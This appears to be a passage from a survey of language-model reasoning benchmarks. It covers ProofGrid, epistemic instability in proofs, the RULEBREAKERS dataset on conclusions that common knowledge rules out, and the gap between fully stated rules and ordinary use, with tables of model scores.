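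Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that background knowledge confounds tests of reasoning. Suppose a model must decide whether two colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. If it has learned the relevant theorem, it can answer "no" as soon as it finds a loop with an odd number of points. That is a valid way to answer, but it mostly shows that the model has learned the theorem.

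Their other example is a school science question about why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road, where the answer is that there is less friction. A person could deduce this from knowing that rough surfaces increase friction and that friction slows things down, or simply remember it. The answer is the same either way, and the question doesn't state the rules that would make the deduction visible.

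ProofGrid also separates models that score about the same on other tests. MATH 500, in the table below, is a set of mathematics problems graded by the final answer.

| Model | MATH 500 | Basic proof writing in ProofGrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 94% |

On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had scored 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

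Arkoudas and Batzoglou take the gap between the two kinds of test as a sign that knowledge inflates scores in mathematics. It probably does, but writing proofs in an unfamiliar language is also a different task from finding a number. Removing meaning also doesn't remove every shortcut, since shortcuts remained in Zhang and colleagues' problems, where the adjectives had no meaning. ProofGrid protects against shortcuts mainly by checking the proofs.

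Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a step in a proof and then reject the same step when shown it alone, a problem the paper calls *epistemic instability*. For example, a model might infer p from "if p then q" and q in the middle of a long proof, but correctly answer that p does not follow when asked about only those two premises. The problem was common even in top models that scored well on individual tasks.

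Such a model cannot simply lack the rule, because it applies the rule correctly in the second case. Models made similar errors in CLUTRR, where they often knew the kinship rules but failed to use them in a longer story. Because of this instability, neither task alone shows how well a model reasons. Its performance at judging single steps would overstate its ability to write proofs, and a failed proof would make it look as if it didn't know the rule.

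### RULEBREAKERS: conclusions that common knowledge rules out

In ProofGrid, "p or q" and "not q" always give p, whatever the letters stand for. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, use sentences where this pattern leads to a conclusion that people reject. One item says that Anne is in either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. The proposed conclusion is that she is in Stockholm:

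Stockholm(anne) ∨ Sweden(anne)
¬Sweden(anne)
Query: Stockholm(anne)

The sign ∨ means "or". A solver proves the query at once, because one of the two options must be true and the second is false. But Stockholm is in Sweden, so someone who is not in Sweden cannot be there. The unstated fact is:

∀x (Stockholm(x) → Sweden(x))

With this fact added, the solver can still prove the conclusion but, as with Tweety, can now prove its opposite too. People usually say that nothing follows, so the marked answer is "no" by the standard of natural-language entailment.

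Each such item has a twin in which the conclusion is acceptable. If Germany replaces Sweden, Anne must be in Stockholm. The dataset has 12,800 pairs, and Chan and colleagues gave a model credit for a pair only if it rejected the first conclusion and accepted the second. Guessing would score 25%, and always answering "yes" would score 0%. They excluded cities that any of the models could not place in the right country. These are the results:

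| Model | Conclusion ruled out | Conclusion acceptable | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 86.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.7% | 100.0% | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 91.0% | 47.6% |
| Phi-3 medium | 38.2% | 89.6% | 29.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 21.1% | 99.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 100.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1% | 100.0% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 accepted every acceptable conclusion and most of the others. "Yes" is the correct formal answer for both kinds of conclusion, so these results do not show that the models are bad at formal reasoning. Some prompts even asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, which is a logician's term.

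Chan and colleagues reworded the prompt to test whether the unclear standard explained the errors. Replacing "entail" with softer words such as "support" made no consistent difference. When the prompt presented the second premise as a fact and asked whether the conclusion was correct given common sense, GPT-4o's score for pairs rose to 31.9%, and the best model, Llama 3 8B, reached 69.1%. The unclear standard therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

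They suggest two causes. One is that models treat unfamiliar names as bare labels. Five of the seven models were more confident about where a city was in the pairs they got right, but the differences were small, and Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o showed the reverse. The other is that models give too little attention to the second premise. The two Llama 3 models gave it the most weight and did best. But neither cause can be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 had the best knowledge of the cities and gave the second premise the third most weight, yet did worst.

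Chan and colleagues did not give this test to people. They rely instead on three psychology studies with 28, 80 and 41 participants, who generally avoided conclusions they recognized as contradicting the facts. The models are also old, and they had to answer in one word. In a separate test, letting GPT-3.5 reason first raised its score for pairs from 50.8% to 65.4%, so newer models that reason at length may do considerably better.

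### What a full list of rules leaves out

A benchmark that states every rule tests whether a model can combine rules, but not whether it can recall rules that are left unstated. RuleTaker problems require some selection, since those in the deletion test averaged about 19 sentences and a proof typically needed between one and six of them. But choosing from 19 sentences is much easier than recalling, from everything one knows, that a car stays at home when its owner walks away.

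Tafjord and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking for a missing fact. In one problem, the model had to list the facts that would each prove that Dave is rough. Under the rules given, young people are smart and smart people are rough, so either "Dave is young" or "Dave is smart" would be enough. The model listed exactly the right facts for about 94% of such questions. However, the missing piece was always a single fact built from a small vocabulary, and the text already included the rules connecting it to the conclusion.

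Clark and colleagues wanted a model to draw only conclusions that the text justifies, but also to tolerate obvious gaps, and they recognized that these goals conflict. Given "Buildings have roofs", they would like it to conclude that a house has a roof even if the text doesn't say that houses are buildings, but not if the text says that houses are *not* buildings. RuleTaker's training teaches a model to draw only justified conclusions, but not to tolerate gaps.

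Chan and colleagues found some evidence that improving formal deduction can make a model worse at applying common knowledge. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on propositional logic accepted 97.2% of the acceptable conclusions, compared with 94.7% for the original model. But it rejected only 20.7% of the conclusions that common knowledge rules out, down from 65.7%. Logic-LM, a system that translates problems for a solver, lowered GPT-3.5's score for pairs from 50.8% to 30.8%. The solver worked correctly, but its input lacked the fact about Stockholm. Results from one trained model and one old pipeline do not prove that the conflict is unavoidable, since different training might teach a model both abilities.

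### Artificial problems and ordinary use

People rarely ask a language model questions like the ones in these benchmarks, such as whether Bob is kind, given that he is round and that big people are rough. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the language of such datasets "rather inauthentic" and FOLIO's style stilted. Someone choosing a model for everyday advice could fairly ask why its score on these problems matters.

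One reply is that some users do need long, correct arguments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that mathematics, science and engineering depend on constructing and justifying them, and they consider writing proofs a more realistic test of this skill than producing a final number. Another reply is that an experiment can be useful because it isolates deduction, even if it doesn't resemble ordinary use.

 

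Arkoudas and Batzoglou criticize ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, for excluding language and so leaving most reasoning with concepts untested. Much the same criticism applies to ProofGrid, whose symbols stand for no concepts. RULEBREAKERS uses language, but its wording is hardly natural, since people wouldn't normally say that Anne is in "either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden".
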